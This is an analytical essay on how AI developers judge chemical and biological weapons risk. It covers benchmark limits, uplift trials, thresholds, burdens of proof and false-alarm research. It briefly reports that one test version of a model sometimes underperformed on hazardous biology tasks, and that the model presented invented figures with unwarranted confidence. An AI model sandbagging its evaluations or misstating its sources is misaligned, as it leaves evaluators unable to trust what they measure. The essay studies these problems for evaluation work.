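Several developers rely on WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the benchmark that Ho and Berg found much less informative than the Virology Capabilities Test. The questions cover knowledge related to chemical weapons but not too sensitive to publish. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) both use the set to assess chemical risk. Amazon makes better use of it in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026)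 by combining it with human uplift studies.

Reflection's assessment of its Beam model reports less evidence on chemical risk than on biological risk. For biology, the company ran four knowledge tests, several agent tasks, a refusal test and a small human trial. For chemistry, *Beam Model Technical Report* cites an outside evaluation but gives results only for WMDP-Chem, on which Beam scored 62.4% and the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection rated the chemical risk "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable models whose weights are already public.

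A score of 62.4% is about what someone would get by knowing half the answers and guessing the rest. The question set is public, so the score could be too high if some of the questions were in Beam's training data. It could also be too low, because Reflection scored each model on the answer letter it assigned the highest probability immediately after the question, which left no chance to reason first. In the biology tests, the models used their highest reasoning effort. Beam was built for reasoning, so the chemistry test may have missed much of what it can do.

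The test is also too small to separate similar models. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Code World Model scored 64.6% and Qwen3-Coder 65.9%, each with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Reflection's verdict depends on comparing Beam with its rivals, and WMDP-Chem allows only a rough comparison. The test cannot show whether any of these models would help someone carry out an attack, as Reflection acknowledges.

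### Ten chemists and Claude Mythos 5

For its chemical evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked chemical-weapons specialists to question the model and rate its help. They rated the uplift at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. Their ratings were higher than the median rating in biology.

That does not necessarily make the model more dangerous in chemistry. If different specialists rated the two fields, the chemists may have been more generous. Specialist-level help may also matter less in chemistry, where attackers have often managed without it and the worst case is less severe.

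In a separate trial, seven chemists with PhDs planned with the model and three with only the internet. Each worked alone, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic calls the participants non-experts, presumably because they did not specialise in weapons. Uplift was mostly moderate, and Anthropic describes the advantage over the internet-only group as significant. It gives no scores or margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether "significant" means statistically significant or just large.

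Ten people can be enough to detect a very large effect. The chemists in the trial can be paired in 21 ways, each with one chemist who had the model and one who didn't. A standard rank test would find a significant difference only if the chemist with the model did better in at least 20 of those pairs. If the model raised scores by one standard deviation, which is a large effect in most research, a trial of this size would miss it about three times in four.

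With only three people in the internet-only group, the baseline is especially uncertain. If all three had failed to produce a workable plan, the true success rate without the model could still have been as high as 63%. One unusually weak or strong chemist could also change the group's average greatly. A trial this small can therefore support a precaution, but it cannot show how much the model helps or rule out a substantial benefit.

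Small trials are better at finding common weaknesses. If a problem affects 30% of users, there is a 92% chance that at least one of seven will run into it. The red-teamers and trial participants reported several such weaknesses. The model made arithmetic errors, so people had to check its calculations by hand. It gave different estimates when asked again, and produced over-optimistic plans that it later revised or retracted. It was also badly calibrated, presenting figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source or invented them.

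These weaknesses protect the public more from novices, who may not know which figures to check, than from experts. Anthropic found that the model gave more help to people with more expertise. The plans also had physical and scale-up problems that the model could not solve. But Anthropic expects better software and prompting to fix some of the weaknesses that red-teamers found in both fields, such as losing track of constraints in long sessions. Evaluators should therefore not count on these weaknesses to last.

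Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. That verdict covers both chemical and biological weapons, so it does not show what Anthropic would have decided on the chemical evidence alone.

### A much larger trial with fixed marks

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria meant to make such verdicts more consistent. They specify who should take part in an uplift trial, what the plans should cover and which results should count as hazardous. The team, from Amazon and the consulting firm Nemesys Insights, then tested an unreleased model with more than 500 people and reached separate verdicts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

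The chemical part had 137 participants, who had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a degree in it. One group of 45 planned a hypothetical attack with the model, and another group of 47 planned one with only the internet. The remaining 45 used the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Technical and security experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

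| Criterion | Mark | Chemical result | Exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | On at least one measure, a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans | No measure qualified | No |
| Expert-level instruction | 10% of the sample | 69% | Yes |
| Technical instruction | 70% of plans | 97.8% | Yes |
| Estimated chance that the attacker releases the agent | 55% | 11% | No |
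| Estimated chance of 100 or more casualties | 3% | 11% | Yes |

Under the framework, a model shows uplift overall only if it exceeds every criterion, so this model passed in chemistry. It showed material uplift only in the radiological assessment. Amazon added radiological safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria when the team retested it.

The trial is far more informative than one with ten people, because an improvement of one standard deviation would almost certainly show up in groups of this size. The team also set its rules in advance, so readers can dispute a particular mark instead of guessing how the evaluators reached their verdict.

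Some of the criteria are weak, though. The test for technical instruction looks for words such as "procedure" and "gram", so a bread recipe might pass it. The results for revised plans are also hard to interpret, because nobody revised a plan without the model. In chemistry, the security experts gave the revised plans better scores on some measures, but four more hours of work could have improved them without AI.

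Requiring a model to exceed every criterion makes false alarms less likely but misses more likely. If a hazardous model had a 90% chance of exceeding each of four independent criteria, it would exceed all four only 66% of the time. The minimum gain has a similar effect. On a probability scale, 10% of the range is ten percentage points, so a model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 3% to 12% would not show material uplift on that measure, despite quadrupling the risk.

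### Past plots as a basis for the marks

The 55% and 3% figures come from an earlier version of START's database, which *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced to researchers. Ackerman also helped write the framework. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 214 (about 55%) led to its use and 11 (about 3%) caused 100 or more casualties. Gupta and colleagues compare these frequencies with the experts' estimates for plans written with the model.

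The marks are attractive because they come from real events instead of a committee's guess. But the recorded plots are very different from the trial's plans. Only about 5% of the attackers who used an agent caused 100 casualties, whereas the technical experts thought the trial's plans were about as likely to cause 100 casualties as to release the agent at all. Participants in the trial were told to aim for at least 100 casualties, while many real attackers had smaller aims.

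The marks also depend on which plots the count includes. In the National Academies' table, one industrial chemical appears in 24 incidents, all of them actual uses. The nerve agent sarin appears in 20, four of them uses, and one toxic industrial compound appears in 23, two of them uses. Basing the mark on one of these groups instead of on all chemical plots would set it at 100%, 20% or 9%. The model's 11% would have exceeded the 9% mark.

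The database may also omit some plots because it uses only public sources. Binder thinks some people who carried out conventional attacks may first have considered and abandoned a chemical or similar one. If there were as many unrecorded failures as recorded plots, the true rate of use would be about 28% instead of 55%. The published mark would then be too high, and evaluators would be more likely to miss a hazardous capability.

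Past frequencies work even less well for disasters that have not happened. None of the 89 biological plots in the data caused 100 casualties, so a threshold based on that frequency would be zero, and any plan with the slightest chance of success would exceed it. Gupta and colleagues instead set the threshold at 4%, because four plots had caused ten or more casualties. The model's biological plans scored 2.6%, which is below the 4% threshold but would have exceeded a threshold of zero.

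The conditions for attacks also change over time. Binder finds that ideologically motivated events have generally declined since about 2000, and that at least 43% of the attacks took place amid insurgencies. An insurgent group's success rate is a poor guide to what a lone attacker could do with an AI model.

Even a perfect historical record would not give the right cut-off, because a frequency doesn't measure how bad each error is. Exceeding a historical mark also doesn't show that the model made the difference. The internet-only plans might have exceeded the 3% mark too, and the trial found no material uplift in chemistry. The internet-only group is a better baseline than history because its members had the same task and graders.

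Past plots are more useful for estimating the harm from a miss. The 387 plots took place over roughly 30 years, about 13 a year, and 3% of them caused 100 or more casualties. If every plotter used a model that doubled that share, there would be one more attack of that size about every three years. If only one in ten used it, there would be one more about every 27 years. An evaluator can assign a value to the harm from those additional attacks and use it to set the cut-off.

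## Combining the evidence and making the call

An evaluator may finish an assessment with a dozen conflicting results. Claude Mythos 5, for example, scored just below the pass mark on one long virology task and well above it on another. Experts who tested it called it the strongest model they had evaluated, but it rarely gave them a new idea. To reach one decision, the evaluator needs a rule for combining results and a default for when the results remain unclear. Both choices affect how likely false alarms and misses are, even if every score is accurate.

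### Two tests instead of one

Suppose evaluators add a second test to the invented one from the earlier example, and each has 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Suppose also that the two tests err independently, so a hazardous model missed by one is no more likely than any other hazardous model to be missed by the other.

If the evaluator restricts any model that tests positive on either test, they miss only the hazardous models that test negative on both, which is 20% of 20%, or 4%. Sensitivity rises to 96%, but specificity falls to 49% because a harmless model has to test negative twice to avoid restriction. If the evaluator restricts a model only when both tests are positive, sensitivity falls to 64% and specificity rises to 91%.

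Here are the results for 1,000 models, 10% of them hazardous.

| Results | Hazardous models | Harmless models | Share that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 64 | 81 | 44% |
| One positive, one negative | 32 | 378 | 7.8% |
| Both negative | 4 | 441 | 0.9% |

The two rules differ only over the 410 models with mixed results. About 12 of these are harmless for every hazardous one, so restricting them makes sense if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The evaluator should release them if a miss is 10 times as bad, but restrict them if it is 50 times as bad.

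A second test can also support decisions that one test could not. At 50 to 1, the cut-off is 2%. One negative result left a 3.1% probability of hazard, which was too high to clear a model, but two negatives leave 0.9%. At 3 to 1, the cut-off is 25%. One positive result raised the probability to only 23%, but two raise it to 44%.

Adding more tests does not help an evaluator who restricts a model on any positive result, or only when every result is positive. With ten such tests, the first rule would flag 97% of harmless models, and the second would catch only 11% of hazardous ones. A majority rule works better. With three tests, restricting on at least two positives gives 90% sensitivity and 78% specificity, both higher than for a single test.

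Counting votes still gives a cheap benchmark the same weight as a large uplift trial. It is better to weight each result by how much it changes the odds of hazard. A positive result on this test multiplies those odds by 2.7 (80% divided by 30%), and a negative one multiplies them by 0.29 (20% divided by 70%). A more accurate test would move the odds further in both directions.

### Tests that share a flaw

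Real tests rarely err independently. If weak elicitation hides an ability on one test, it will probably hide it on the next.

Suppose the second test misses 60% of the hazardous models the first one missed, instead of 20%. Then 12 of the 100 hazardous models test negative twice, instead of four. If the tests still err independently on harmless models, a model that tests negative twice has a 2.6% probability of being hazardous, and an evaluator with a 2% cut-off can no longer clear it. The second test would have to catch more than about 56% of the hazardous models the first one missed for two negatives to be enough at 50 to 1. If both tests always made the same errors, the second would add no information.

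The assessment of Mythos 5 may have had this kind of flaw. Anthropic used one early helpful-only version for the red-teaming, the uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests. On a small fraction of hazardous or dual-use biology tasks, that version showed some tendency to consider refusing or to underperform. Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but any effect would have lowered all three sets of results at once. The automated CB-2 tests used the final model, so they are a more independent check.

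Reflection's assessment of Beam had a similar weakness. The same three AI models judged the answers on an advanced biology test, a DNA-screening task and a refusal test. If these judges were too lenient or too strict, all three results would be wrong in related ways.

An evaluator who can run only one more test should therefore choose one with different weaknesses from those already used. After a question benchmark, a trial with people would add more evidence than a second benchmark with the same format and marking.

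### Screening first and confirming later

Like doctors, evaluators can also start with a cheap, sensitive test and follow up positive results with a more expensive, more specific one.

Suppose a benchmark catches 98% of hazardous models and clears 50% of harmless ones, and an uplift trial is right 95% of the time for both kinds of model. Of the 1,000 models, the benchmark clears 452, two of which are hazardous. The other 548 go on to the trial, which flags 93 hazardous models and about 22 harmless ones. About four in five of the restricted models are hazardous, and the evaluators run 548 trials instead of 1,000.

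Running the trial on every model would flag 95 hazardous models and 45 harmless ones. By comparison, screening first misses two more hazardous models and halves the false alarms. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the two differences nearly cancel out, and screening first is the better choice because it saves money on trials. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the two extra misses outweigh the false alarms avoided, and an evaluator who can afford it may prefer to run the trial on every model.

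The sensitive test has to come first, because evaluators don't retest the models it clears. If the first test caught only 80% of hazardous models, the sequence could catch at most 80%, however good the trial was.

Running the tests in sequence also creates a waiting period, which can last months if the second test is a laboratory trial. During the wait, the developer has a worrying result that it does not fully trust and has to decide what to do with the model.

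### Three burdens of proof

A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. AI developers use three.

A developer can restrict any model for which it has not ruled out the hazard. This makes sense if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, and it suits cheap benchmarks, which are better at showing that a model lacks a hazardous capability than at showing that it has one. The typical error is a false alarm, and false alarms become more common as models improve. Models pass one cheap benchmark after another until none can rule out the hazard, and the developer then restricts every leading model, including any that are harmless.

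An evaluator can instead restrict a model only once the evidence shows that it is hazardous. Restrictions take something away from identifiable people now, who can reasonably ask for evidence that would persuade a sceptic. The typical error under this approach is to miss a real hazard, because persuasive tests are slow and the only conclusive proof may be an attack. In the two-test example, even two positive results leave the probability of hazard at 44%. An evaluator who required a probability above 50% before restricting the model would release it, which amounts to treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

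The third option is to compare the model with others that people can already get. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes the "marginal" risk that one developer adds from the "absolute" risk if all developers had similar models and practices. Restricting a model achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable one. The typical error with this comparison is to miss risk that builds up gradually. If each new model is only 5% more capable than the best one available, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the best model is 63% more capable. Anthropic says it assesses both kinds of risk, so its assessment of absolute risk should at least show a gradual rise.

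| Burden of proof | Decision at 7.8% (mixed results) | Works best when | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict unless hazard is ruled out | Restrict | Safeguards are cheap and the harm would be severe | False alarm |
| Restrict only once hazard is ruled in | Release | Safeguards are costly and the developer can reverse a mistake | Miss |
| Compare with available models | Release if an equal is already available without safeguards | Attackers can easily get the alternative | A gradual miss |

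### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. After the inconclusive planning trial, the company said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who had basic scientific training, so it activated the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which combine classifiers with stronger security against theft.

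OpenAI applied the same burden of proof in July 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The later laboratory trial makes it somewhat more likely that both verdicts were false alarms. It doesn't show that either decision was wrong, because the trial had low power and neither company had its results at the time. Opus 4's classifiers were also narrow, so a false alarm would have done most users very little harm. If a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm, restricting the model was right at any probability of hazard above 1%, and an uplift of 2.53 times could hardly have lowered the probability that far.

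The same reasoning supports broad safeguards less strongly. When a developer blocks most biology topics, as Anthropic did a year later with Fable 5, a false alarm does more harm, so the cut-off is higher.

### Claude Mythos 5: below the threshold but restricted

In June 2026, Anthropic set opposite burdens of proof for Mythos 5 on the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, it looked for evidence that the model had crossed the threshold and concluded that it had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

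The strongest evidence for crossing CB-2 came from the tabletop exercise on protecting rice. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, although two of the specialists were world-leading. On average, graders estimated that such plans would have taken 72.5 working days without AI.

This is directly relevant to CB-2 because, if generalists with the model can match world-leading specialists, scarce expertise is no longer much of a barrier.

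If the model had completely erased the specialists' advantage, generalists would have taken the top two places only one time in five. Suppose they would have done so one time in 20 if the specialists had kept their advantage. The result is then four times as likely if the model erased the advantage, so an evaluator who had put the probability of that at 20% would raise it to 50%. That is a large shift for one exercise. But no team worked without the model, so the winning generalists may have been better scientists or had better AI partners. The exercise also covered only one field, and nobody tested the plans in practice.

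Two other findings supported the same conclusion. Anthropic took Mythos 5's resistance to misleading data in the gene-therapy virus task as a sign of better scientific judgement. Several red-teamers reported that the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

The main evidence against crossing was that Mythos 5 was weak at open-ended thinking. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also tended to follow whatever approach the user proposed, and sometimes carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, planned catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan.

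Anthropic also discounted the model's good results for two broader reasons. AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best science out of Mythos 5 took a lot of expertise in both science and AI. The need for expertise is a stronger reason to discount the results for CB-1 than for CB-2, because a novice may have no such expertise, but the well-funded team in the CB-2 threshold could recruit people who are good at using AI.

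Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 even though its official verdict was that the model had not crossed the threshold. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances of success, and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic therefore acted as though the probability of serious harm was above the cut-off for restrictions.

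These restrictions protect less well against the most capable attackers. Anthropic wrote that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted model, for example by stealing its weights, though it did not think such states were prioritising this. A miss on CB-2 could therefore do harm even with every classifier in place, if it led the company to delay better security.

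### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic again judged that a model fell short of CB-2 when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The system card's results, which Mowshowitz quotes, come from exercises with two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

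Other results were less impressive. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited studies that had little to do with the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the best report, so there is no sign that the model had made specialists unnecessary, but one report is weak evidence either way.

The 15-day figure can't be compared with the 72.5 days estimated for Mythos 5 in June, because the exercises were different. It is much lower even though Mythos 5.2 is the stronger model. Without a fixed task, evaluators can tell that Mythos 5.2 improved on Opus 5.5, but not how far Anthropic's models have moved towards CB-2 since the summer.

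Mowshowitz, who agreed with the verdict, thinks most such decisions turn out well, but he describes the assessments as "a function of vibes". He also doubts the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The safeguards did not depend much on the verdict. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty", but kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. In November, it again put strong biology safeguards on the public version. Anthropic officially placed three models in a row below the threshold and restricted the public version of each for use in biology.

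### Beam and the comparison with open models

Reflection used the third burden of proof for Beam, whose weights anyone can download. *Beam Model Technical Report* supports the "Limited" rating for biology largely by comparing Beam with 12 other open-weight models.

| Knowledge test | Beam | Expert reference score | Beam's rank out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
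| Advanced biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology, text questions only | 52% | 21.1% | Tied for 3rd |
| Human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |

Beam's first place on the pathogen test does not undermine the rating. It led the next model by 0.3 percentage points, and the margin of error on the 100-question test is about ten points. Beam also came 11th on both DNA-related agent tasks. If the other models are as capable as they seem, publishing Beam gives an attacker little that isn't already available.

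A developer that had to rule out the hazard could not have cleared Beam on this evidence, because Beam beat the expert reference on all four tests. The small planning trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3 does not supply the missing evidence. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

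The trial is too small to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. Even if a quarter of novices could get a high score with Beam, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance that a group of ten included none of them. The Kimi K3 user's score of 56 is another reason to run a larger trial, with an internet-only group, before calling either model harmless.

Beam's refusals add only limited protection. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests in one test, the second-highest rate among the 13 models, but people who download the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. The rating therefore depends mainly on what other open models can do.

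All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test. If that level of knowledge is dangerous, the danger existed before Beam, and the comparison can't reveal it. A developer that uses only this burden never has to decide whether the level all the models have reached is acceptable.

### Why end-state thresholds favour "not crossed"

A threshold can describe an end state, such as the ability to support a weapons project from start to finish. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, covers everything from designing an agent to testing and deploying it.

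An evaluator needs evidence about every step to conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold, but one missing step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Evaluators can't ethically test the whole process, so some step will always lack direct evidence. Anthropic listed its inability to test Mythos 5's biological designs among the limitations that counted against the model having crossed the CB-2 threshold, but an untested design may work. Treating missing evidence as evidence that the model is below the threshold makes a miss more likely, even if everyone involved is honest.

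Arithmetic justifies some of this caution. If a project has five independent steps and an evaluator is 80% sure that the model can do each one, the probability that it can do all five is only 33%.

A model can make a project much more likely to succeed without helping with every step, if people can do the missing step themselves. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of completing each of five steps on its own, and so about a 3% chance of completing the project. A model raises the team's chance to 90% on four steps but doesn't help with the fifth. The chance of completing the project rises to about 33%, more than ten times what it was. An evaluator who asks only whether the model can support the whole project would miss almost all of that increase.

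The bias towards "not crossed" depends on the burden of proof as well as the threshold's wording. CB-1 also describes an end state, a weapon that someone has made and deployed, but Anthropic treats its leading models as having crossed it unless strong evidence shows otherwise. The bias is strongest when a threshold describes an end state and evaluators must show that the hazard is present before they treat the threshold as crossed.

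### From yes-or-no thresholds to overall risk

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. The company also publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together, including those it uses only internally.

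The February report considered the threat, the models' abilities and the safeguards, and then rated the risk in words. It called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic also argued that continuing to develop and release AI passed a cost-benefit test for society.

There is a good case for this change because capability is only one part of expected harm. A capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. Thresholds also don't cover every reason to hold a model back. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its cybersecurity skills, and said the policy had not required this.

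A label like "low" can hide large changes in risk. In February, Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups make new weapons. By June, it thought Mythos 5 could help them significantly. It described the risk as low both times, although in June it added that the risk was higher than for any previous model. Without a number, readers can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tripled.

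Between those two verdicts, Anthropic also rewrote the CB-2 threshold, a change listed among the policy updates in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same models might well have met it.

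In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only replacing scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help. The five-step example supports this criticism, since a model can make a team far more likely to succeed without replacing its rarest expert. He also complains that the company sometimes concedes a version of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

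The revision replaces "significantly help", which was vague enough to cover a very good literature search, with "functionally substitute", which at least identifies a specific barrier. The new threshold may also be stricter about harm, since it includes damage on the scale of COVID-19, whereas in February Anthropic described the threat as damage far beyond that. But changing a threshold just as models approach it makes the resulting verdict hard to trust. Applying both wordings to the next few models would show how much the change mattered.

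### Intermediate warning levels

Developers could keep end-state thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something evaluators can measure, such as how much faster people complete a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would decide in advance which safeguards to add at each level. Partial evidence would then be a reason to add safeguards, and a developer that wanted to ignore a warning would have to explain why.

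Suppose Anthropic had set a warning level at 30 working days saved in a tabletop exercise. Mythos 5 would have triggered it with 72.5 days, and Anthropic would have based its restrictions on a published rule instead of its own discretion. But Mythos 5.2 would have fallen short with 15 days, because it was tested on a different exercise. Warning levels work only if evaluators keep the task fixed or rerun older models on each new task.

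Monitoring several barriers also raises the chance of a false alarm. If evaluators monitor six barriers with independent tests, and each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 47% chance of triggering at least one. A single warning should therefore lead to a modest response, such as closer monitoring or a further test, and stronger safeguards should require several warnings.

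### Harder tests agreed in advance

Developers often respond to a worrying score by making a harder test. That can be good science, since passing an easy test proves little. But if they do it every time, the burden of proof shifts to those who say the model is dangerous, without anyone deciding that it should. A model can be dangerous long before evaluators have a test that convinces sceptics.

It would be better to agree early on a test that would persuade both sides. For example, several hundred novices, half of them with access to an AI model, could each get a budget and about three months to produce a harmless virus from start to finish. Such a trial would cover the planning and purchasing that the 2025 laboratory trial left out.

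People would also have to agree on the result that would justify restrictions. Some might act if 5% of the AI group succeeded, while others would want 50%. The cost ratio helps here because each side would have to explain what its number implies about the harm from a miss. Developers have not yet set such thresholds even for new tests of their own. OpenAI, for example, has yet to set one for the simulated laboratory exercise that Turner describes.

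### Safety margins

A developer can also add safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level, to allow for measurement error and for progress before the next test. Suppose that a score of 80 would be dangerous, that models typically gain ten points between tests, and that a test's random error has a standard deviation of five points. To be 95% sure of acting in time, the developer should add safeguards when a model scores 62, which leaves ten points for progress and about eight for error.

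Models that score between 62 and 80 may then face restrictions they do not yet need. The margin causes these false alarms, so its size should depend on the cost ratio. A margin also does not protect against an error that lowers every score by 20 points.

Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 amount to a margin below CB-2, although the company did not say in advance how wide the margin would be. In August, Anthropic defended its remaining limits on dual-use biology partly by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such skilled adversaries are a reason for a wider margin at CB-2, where the concern is capable teams, but they have little bearing on help for novices.

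### Provisional safeguards with a review date

When the evidence is unclear, a developer can add safeguards for a fixed period and announce when it will review them and which results would lead it to relax them. This limits the harm from a false alarm while still protecting the public if the model turns out to be dangerous.

The August revision that Constantin reported shows that Fable 5's classifiers were partly provisional. But the system card had set no deadline for improving them, so biologists could not plan their work around one.

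Without a review date, a precautionary verdict can become a basis for later ones without being rechecked, because Anthropic treats stronger models as CB-1 partly on the basis of its earlier verdicts. A review of the Opus 4 verdict after the laboratory trial could have tested whether the original doubts were sound.

The developer also has to decide what happens if the review date arrives without new evidence. It has an incentive to delay the tests if the safeguards lapse automatically, and little reason to run them if the safeguards continue by default. A sensible compromise is to extend the safeguards once, publicly explain why, and require a decision at the next review.

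A developer can't add safeguards to an open-weight model after publishing the weights, so the provisional step has to be a delay. Suppose that mixed results from two tests put the probability of hazard at 7.8%, and that a trial due in three months will settle whether the model is hazardous. Suppose also that releasing a hazardous model does ten times as much harm per year as restricting a harmless one. If both errors lasted a year, the cut-off for delaying would be a 9% probability of hazard, and the developer should publish. But if nobody else would publish an equally capable model for two years, a mistaken release would do harm for two years, while a mistaken delay would last only three months. The mistaken release would then do 80 times as much harm as the mistaken delay, so the cut-off would fall to about 1.2%, and the developer should wait for the trial.

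## Reporting the result and keeping credibility

A verdict protects people only if the developer, officials and the public believe it enough to act on it. Each false alarm may make people more likely to ignore the next warning. Developers have issued too few warnings about AI to test this, but weather services have issued many, and researchers have studied how people respond when most of them are false alarms.

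### Tornado warnings and tornado deaths

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, a fraction forecasters call the false-alarm ratio. It is a share of all warnings, whereas specificity is a share of all harmless cases.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used differences in the false-alarm ratio across the country to study how it relates to casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They controlled for factors such as a tornado's strength and how early the warning came. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They concluded that the weather service was already near the best trade-off, and could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

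Deaths are the outcome that matters, but the study did not record whether people chose to take shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people in counties with recent tornado warnings what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. If the ratio entered the calculation in percentage points, as seems likely, a ratio ten points higher went with almost 40% lower odds of sheltering. The researchers urged caution because most earlier work on hazards had found no such effect.

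A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), later surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found that the false-alarm ratio in their county did not predict whether they took protective action. But the average ratio in these counties was almost 90%, and about 30% of the participants lived where every tornado warning in five years had been false. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if warnings were usually right.

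People also have a poor idea of how many warnings are false alarms. In Trainor's survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Japan, found no link between the real and perceived ratios. Those who thought flood warnings were often false were less likely to evacuate, whatever the real record. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act. Lim and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take protective action. The surveys make a cry-wolf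 effect plausible but not dependable, and suggest that a warner's reputation for accuracy can matter as much as its actual record.

### Advice with a probability attached

An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road-maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised the students, and the researchers varied how cautious its advice was. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results for 354 students.

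| Computer advises salting if the chance of frost is at least | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights without advice to salt (of 18) | Students' trust (1 to 6) | Compliance (1.00 = advice had no influence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the computer's advice slightly more when it gave fewer false alarms, but it then missed many more freezes. The least cautious computer missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students' decisions matched its advice no more often than if they had never seen it.

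Some students also saw the probability of frost beside the advice. When the computer's cut-off was 20%, this reduced the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. Perfect decisions would have cost $920. These students also followed the advice more. They may have trusted the forecasts more too, but that difference could be due to chance. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% without showing the probability made no significant difference to cost, compliance or trust.

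The participants were students playing for a few dollars, and the ratio varied only between 53% and 68%, so the experiment can't show how a much better record would affect trust. Other research gives some support to the finding about probabilities. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people understood the danger better and trusted the warning more when it included a probability than when it showed only an outline on a map, although colour-coding caused some misunderstandings.

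### From thousands of warnings to a handful

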